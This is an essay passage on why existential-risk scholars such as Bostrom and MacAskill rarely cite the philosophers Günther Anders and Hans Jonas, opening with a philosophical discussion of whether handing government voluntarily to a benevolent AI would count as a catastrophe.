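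Suppose people handed government over to an AI that set taxes, settled disputes and ran hospitals better than any government has, without killing or imprisoning anyone. Arguments about extinction would not apply, because humanity would be in no danger of dying out. Bostrom's calculation of life expectancy would support the change. It might count as a catastrophe under his older definition of existential risk, but only if self-government is part of humanity's potential, which the definition does not specify.

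The American bill's clause on disempowerment would not clearly cover a voluntary handover of power, because it concerns systems able to plan and execute a seizure of power. The bill would still ban any system capable enough to receive that power. The Future of Life Institute lists the erosion of dignity and human control among its concerns, alongside extinction, but does not explain what would be wrong with losing control to a ruler who governed well.

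Jonas wanted to preserve people who are capable of responsibility. His model of responsibility was the parent, who looks after a child so that one day it can look after itself. Humanity under a perfect guardian would be like a child that never grew up. It might be happy, but Jonas would still say that it had lost the capacity for responsibility that made its survival a duty.

The obvious objection is that most people in history had no part in governing yet lived responsible lives. A medieval peasant could not choose his king, but he could be a good or bad father and neighbour. People today also leave interest rates to central bankers and diagnoses to doctors. Jonas does not say how much decision-making people may hand over, or how many drugs or operations would make a life less than genuine.

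Amodei's distinction between governing and performing a task helps, but the line between them can move. A city that lets software control its traffic lights has handed over a task. If the same software later decides which districts get new roads, because its forecasts are better than the council's, it has begun to govern, perhaps without anyone having voted on that. A more useful test may be whether people can take a decision back from the software and would still know how to make it. They could after a month, but after sixty years everyone who had planned a road without the software might be dead.

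Jonas's view does not rule out every transfer of power to an AI. He ranked the existence of humanity above its essence, so if people were about to destroy themselves and only an AI guardian could prevent it, he would have had to consider accepting one. He would also have had reason to ask that the guardian do no more than prevent the disaster, and that people be able to dismiss it afterwards. This reasoning would not extend to an AI that merely promised to govern better than people can, because humanity's survival would not depend on it.

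A vote would not settle the matter either, because the voters would also be deciding for their grandchildren, who might grow up without the institutions or skills to reverse the decision. A large majority might welcome an AI government, especially if their present one was corrupt, and their support would meet the October statement's requirement of public backing.

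## Why existential-risk studies seldom cites Anders and Jonas

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), the paper in which Bostrom defined existential risk, lists 104 works, none by Anders or Jonas. Bostrom complains in it that scholars had done more work "on the life-habits of the dung fly" than on such risks. Fifteen of the listed works are his own, some co-written, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote or co-wrote eight more. About twenty others deal with microscopic machines, robots and intelligent computers. On nuclear war, Bostrom cites Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* and the film *Dr. Strangelove*, and says he has nothing to add to the vast literature on nuclear strategy.

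Twenty years later little had changed. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought the ideas of Bostrom's Oxford circle to a wide public. Its bibliography lists hundreds of works, including an essay by Kant in German, a Reddit post, a 1977 Atari game and the disaster film *Armageddon*, but nothing by Anders or Jonas.

Kim Hecker's 2018 Cambridge dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, draws on a wide range of the field's books, articles, blog posts and institute web pages. Hecker noticed that writers in the field neglected history and political theory, and that they thought they were almost alone in studying existential risk. In 2009 Bostrom counted three serious books and one major paper on the subject, and in 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that only a small community of serious thinkers had addressed it.

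Two reading lists and one survey cannot show that nobody in the field ever cited either man. Bostrom himself cited Jonas once.

### An opponent in a footnote

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom 2005) argues against "bioconservatives" such as Leon Kass, who want to ban many technologies that would alter human nature. One objection to these technologies, which Bostrom takes from Jonas, is that parents who choose their child's genes become tyrants over that child. Jonas wrote that today's planners would have power over defenceless descendants, and called the result "the future bondage of the living to the dead".

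Bostrom gives two replies. First, later generations will have better technology than their ancestors, so they could make themselves less intelligent or die sooner if for some strange reason they wanted to. Second, the alternative to choice is chance, which he considers worse because nature harms and kills people.

The second reply is a good one for inherited disease, but the first assumes that people with altered genes could still want something different. Jonas most feared that some people would make others docile, and docile people might be able to undo the change but not want to. Bostrom and Jonas agree that the world of *Brave New World* is horrible. Bostrom says that its inhabitants are stunted rather than posthuman, and that Huxley described the deliberate crippling of human abilities, the opposite of what transhumanists propose. He thinks that people can avoid such a world by leaving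 decisions about genetic changes to individuals, whereas Jonas thought that they might drift into it through many small steps that each looked harmless.

Bostrom's footnote refers to *Technik, Medizin und Ethik* (1985), a German collection whose subtitle describes it as putting the "Prinzip Verantwortung" into practice, so the title of Jonas's main book appears in Bostrom's notes. He may not have consulted either volume. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Bostrom discusses next, had quoted the same passage from Jonas, and Bostrom gives page numbers for his quotations from the books of Kass, Francis Fukuyama and Habermas but not for the Jonas quotation.

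He also overlooked Jonas as a possible ally. Earlier in the same paper, he says that anyone about to launch a superintelligence should have to make a strong case that doing so would be safer than the alternative. Jonas too wanted the people who take such a risk to remove the doubt.

The early field had values that Jonas opposed. Bostrom helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and the journal that printed his 2002 paper had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. In that paper he counts "technological arrest", a permanent failure to develop technology, as an existential disaster. He concludes that without technology humanity could not avoid existential disaster, which is true by his definition. The modest society that Jonas hoped for would therefore count as an existential disaster if it lasted for ever.

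A clash of values explains why Bostrom treated Jonas as an opponent in 2005, but not why he left Jonas out in 2002, when he could have argued with him about technological restraint. Authors usually cite the people they disagree with, and Bostrom quotes Kass twice at length because he thinks Kass is wrong.

How English-speaking readers came across Jonas may explain more. He was a fellow of the Hastings Center and wrote on medical experiments, brain death and cloning. One of his warmest American admirers was Kass, who later advised President George W. Bush on bioethics. A transhumanist who followed these debates would have known Jonas as a critic of genetic engineering and had little reason to look in his work for a theory of human survival. This is conjecture, though it fits the one citation well.

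### What people could read in English

The most obvious reason for the neglect of Anders is the language barrier. A full English translation of *The Obsolescence of the Human* appeared only in December 2025, sixty-nine years after the first German volume. Hecker had to translate passages from Anders for the dissertation.

But much of what Anders wrote about the bomb had been in English for decades. The *Dissent* essay, the Eatherly letters and the "Theses for the Atomic Age" had all appeared by 1962, and a researcher looking for philosophers on human extinction could have found them in a good library. His account of Promethean shame did not appear in English until 2016, but it matters least to the argument about extinction.

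Jonas's absence is harder to explain this way. He published "Technology and Responsibility" in English in 1973, six years before his German book, and *The Imperative of Responsibility* had been available in English for eighteen years when Bostrom wrote his paper. Bostrom also cites an 1891 Leipzig edition of Schopenhauer, so he did not limit himself to books in English.

Translation still seems to have made some difference, judging by two outside critiques of the field. Hecker, who could read Anders in German, chose him as a main guide, together with Heidegger and Arendt. In *Calamity Theory*, the Canadian literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods (2021) complain that the field ignores the existentialist tradition. Their chapter on that tradition discusses Jonas at length in English but never mentions Anders. They clearly do not dislike philosophers like him, so the lack of a translation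 may well be the reason, though two cases are not many.

In France, Dupuy draws on both Anders and Jonas. A French translation of Jonas's book had been available since 1990, and the first volume of Anders's *The Obsolescence of the Human* appeared in French in 2002, the same year Dupuy published his main book on catastrophe. Dupuy trained as an engineer and writes about game theory and nuclear deterrence, so an interest in formal reasoning did not stop him from reading them. But he also worked in a country where philosophers commonly read Heidegger's students, so we cannot tell from his example whether the translations or that tradition mattered more.

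### Who read whose drafts

Most philosophers in the English-speaking world belong to the analytic tradition, which values explicit definitions and step-by-step argument and often borrows from logic and decision theory. Anders and Jonas came from phenomenology. Anders exaggerated on purpose, and Jonas based his ethics on a theory of being that most analytic philosophers would reject immediately. It would be natural for Bostrom, who cites David Lewis on probability and Richard Jeffrey on decision theory, to pass over both.

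But the field's founders tolerated strange metaphysics when it came from someone they knew. Bostrom calls *The End of the World* (1996), by the Canadian philosopher John Leslie, excellent. In *Value and Existence*, published the same year as Jonas's main book, Leslie had argued that the universe exists because it is good that it exists. This is a bolder claim than any Jonas made. Jonas held only that what is good ought to exist, not that its goodness could make it exist.

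Parfit (1984) thanks Leslie for comments on a full draft of *Reasons and Persons*, and Bostrom thanks him for comments on the 2002 paper. Bostrom also thanks Hanson and several others interested in future technology, and mentions presenting an early version to an audience at the Foresight Institute, a Californian nanotechnology organisation. None of these people had any particular reason to suggest Anders or Jonas.

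Other omissions support this explanation. The 2002 list leaves out *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), in which the American journalist Jonathan Schell argued that a nuclear war might destroy humanity and prevent all future generations from being born. Schell wrote clear English, first published his argument in *The New Yorker* and sold many copies, so neither language nor academic tradition can explain his absence. The list also omits Bertrand Russell, although he and Albert Einstein had warned in 1955 that nuclear war might end the human race.

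Many people now regard Parfit as one of the field's founders. In a 2013 paper, after the field had started, Bostrom quoted Parfit's comparison between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Researchers can therefore recognize a forerunner after their field has started, and they recognized Parfit because his argument supported what they were already doing. Jonas's argument supports only part of that work, because it gives a reason to prevent extinction but none to fill the galaxy.

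The two lines of descent were partly connected through Russell, who wrote a preface to the Eatherly letters and in the 1960s invited Anders to sit on his international tribunal on American war crimes in Vietnam. Anyone who traced the subject back through Russell would have come across Anders fairly soon. People in the field apparently did not do this, perhaps because they thought the nuclear debate was over or was someone else's concern.

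### Diagnosis and repair

Hecker attributes the neglect to the field's practical purpose. Its researchers want to list the worst dangers, estimate them and persuade governments and companies to reduce them. History and political theory are mostly reflective, so they seem to offer these researchers little. In Hecker's view, Heidegger, Arendt and Anders saw the same transformation that worries researchers today, but their aim was to understand it.

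This fits Heidegger very well. According to Hecker, Heidegger thought that any action guided by a technological view of the world would only make the danger worse, and he saw even the wish to save the species as a form of the will to mastery. That view is no help to someone trying to prevent an engineered plague. Hecker puts Arendt and Anders in a middle position because they shared much of Heidegger's criticism but still wanted people to act.

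This explanation fits Jonas much less well. He stated an imperative, a method for discovering values and a rule for conflicting forecasts, all meant for decision-makers. His rule for forecasts, whether or not it is a good one, belongs in any discussion of maximin. Bostrom's 2002 paper discusses maximin and the precautionary principle, whose stronger versions he thinks can easily become simplistic. He cites an American handbook and an article in *Science* on precaution, but not Jonas.

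The contrast between practical research and history has also weakened since Hecker wrote. MacAskill's bibliography includes well over a dozen works on slavery and its abolition, because he wanted to know whether moral progress was inevitable. His aims were practical, but he still read the history that helped him answer his questions. That history did not include a German debate about the atomic bomb.

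Hecker also argues that the field loses something by neglecting Anders and Jonas. According to Hecker, its researchers treat the future as an optimisation problem, in which the range of possible technologies determines which futures people consider, and they want to save humanity with a way of thinking that cannot explain what humanity is. This charge is too strong, since a lifeguard can save a drowning man without a theory of persons. It is fairer when researchers speak of saving humanity's potential, because they then need some idea of what would fulfil that potential and what would only replace it.

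Political scientists also neglected existential-risk studies. In 2018 Hecker could find only two who had referred to work in the field, both in passing. Scholars who knew Anders and Arendt well had not tried to bring them to the field's attention, and nobody had made a comparison that a researcher in Oxford might have come across.

Funding might be another reason. Hecker names Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Bill Gates and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the field's supporters, and rich technologists may prefer philosophers who see better technology as the solution. But I know of no evidence that donors have influenced which philosophers researchers cite, and some of these donors have paid for research on the dangers of the industry that made them rich.

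### What "existential" means

Schuster and Woods criticize the field more sharply, saying they have never seen anyone in it discuss what "existential" means, although philosophers from Kierkegaard to Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir made it the name of a tradition. Existentialists start from the life of a particular person who has a body, depends on others, will die, and has to make sense of this without any guarantee. Schuster and Woods do not accept the old division between analytic and continental philosophy as an excuse, since the field claims to be interdisciplinary.

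The word "existential" alone is a weak reason to criticize existential-risk studies for neglecting existentialist philosophy. Logicians use an "existential quantifier" to state only that something exists, and nobody criticizes them for omitting existentialists such as Kierkegaard. Bostrom likewise used the adjective for threats to humanity's existence, and he defined it.

Their complaint about values is more serious. They argue that Bostrom regards mortality and frailty as problems to solve, and so wants to save humanity by removing the condition that gives people something to care about. They write that for him "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential". They answer him with Jonas, whose book they read as an existentialist criticism of transhumanism, and quote his remark that people can be responsible only for "the changeable and the perishable". They take Jonas to mean that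 people owe later generations a future and the ability to have duties, but not perfection.

They exaggerate what transhumanism could achieve. Someone who lived for a thousand years could still lose a friend, waste a century or die in an accident, and so would still have plenty to be anxious about. They also mention an informal poll in which Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg found that many transhumanists were "clearly existentialist in outlook" and had turned to transhumanism to find meaning in life.

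Knowing existentialism better might not have brought Bostrom closer to Jonas. Schuster and Woods discuss Ray Brassier, a philosopher who knows Heidegger's work well and rejects its conclusions. Brassier asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as facts that nobody may change, and he wants people to use technology to remake the human condition for the sake of justice. He came from the left and had read the books Bostrom supposedly missed, yet he reached a position near Bostrom's.

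A defender of the field can also argue that researchers may reach sound conclusions without knowing their predecessors. In 1900 the botanists Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns published rules of heredity that Gregor Mendel had worked out more than thirty years earlier. Both said they had found the rules before reading him. If so, not knowing his work did not make their results less sound, because heredity in pea plants does not depend on whether anyone has read Mendel.

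This reply is good for someone who estimates the risk from asteroids but less good in ethics, where no experiment corrects a philosopher who has overlooked an objection. Jonas asked how anyone could assume that future humanity would consent to a gamble with its existence, and that question still plays only a small part in arguments about AI. People might have thought of it without reading him, but they would probably have thought of it sooner if they had.

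Anders believed that even the nihilists of the nineteenth century had never imagined the world itself disappearing. But Schuster and Woods quote a fable that Nietzsche drafted in 1873, in which clever animals on a distant star invent knowledge, then die when the star cools. Nietzsche adds that when the human intellect is gone, "nothing will have happened". Anders later imagined almost the same words written over humanity's door.

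### New readers

Historians have begun to connect the two literatures. In *X-Risk* (2020), Thomas Moynihan argues that people could not think seriously about human extinction until the Enlightenment, when they stopped assuming that nature would always replace whatever it lost. He distinguishes the religious apocalypse, which completes a moral story, from extinction, which leaves nobody for whom the story could have meaning. Anders made much the same distinction between a catastrophe that leads to a kingdom and one that leads to nothing. But Moynihan dates the idea of human extinction to about two centuries before the atomic bomb, which counts against Anders's belief that his generation was the first to face it.

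In *Human Extinction* (2023), Émile Torres, who once wrote as a member of the field and is now one of its fiercest critics, distinguishes two views of why extinction would be bad. On the "equivalence view", it is bad only because of how people would die, so a painless and voluntary extinction would be no tragedy. On the "further-loss view", something more would be lost. Anders, Jonas and Parfit all count as further-loss theorists, since each thought that extinction would be worse than the deaths it involved. They disagreed about the further loss, which for Anders included the past, for Jonas the existence of responsible beings, and for Parfit the rest of human history.

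The new translation has also brought Anders more readers, and reviewers immediately applied his ideas to AI. But the rediscovery has mostly taken place outside existential-risk studies, since most people who have recently written about him in English, such as Schwarz, Dawsey, Bousquet and Brewer, are political theorists, historians or philosophers who don't work in the field.

If language was the main obstacle, existential-risk researchers should start citing Anders over the next few years. Jonas's example gives some reason to doubt that it was, because they seldom cite him even though his book has been available in English for forty-two years.
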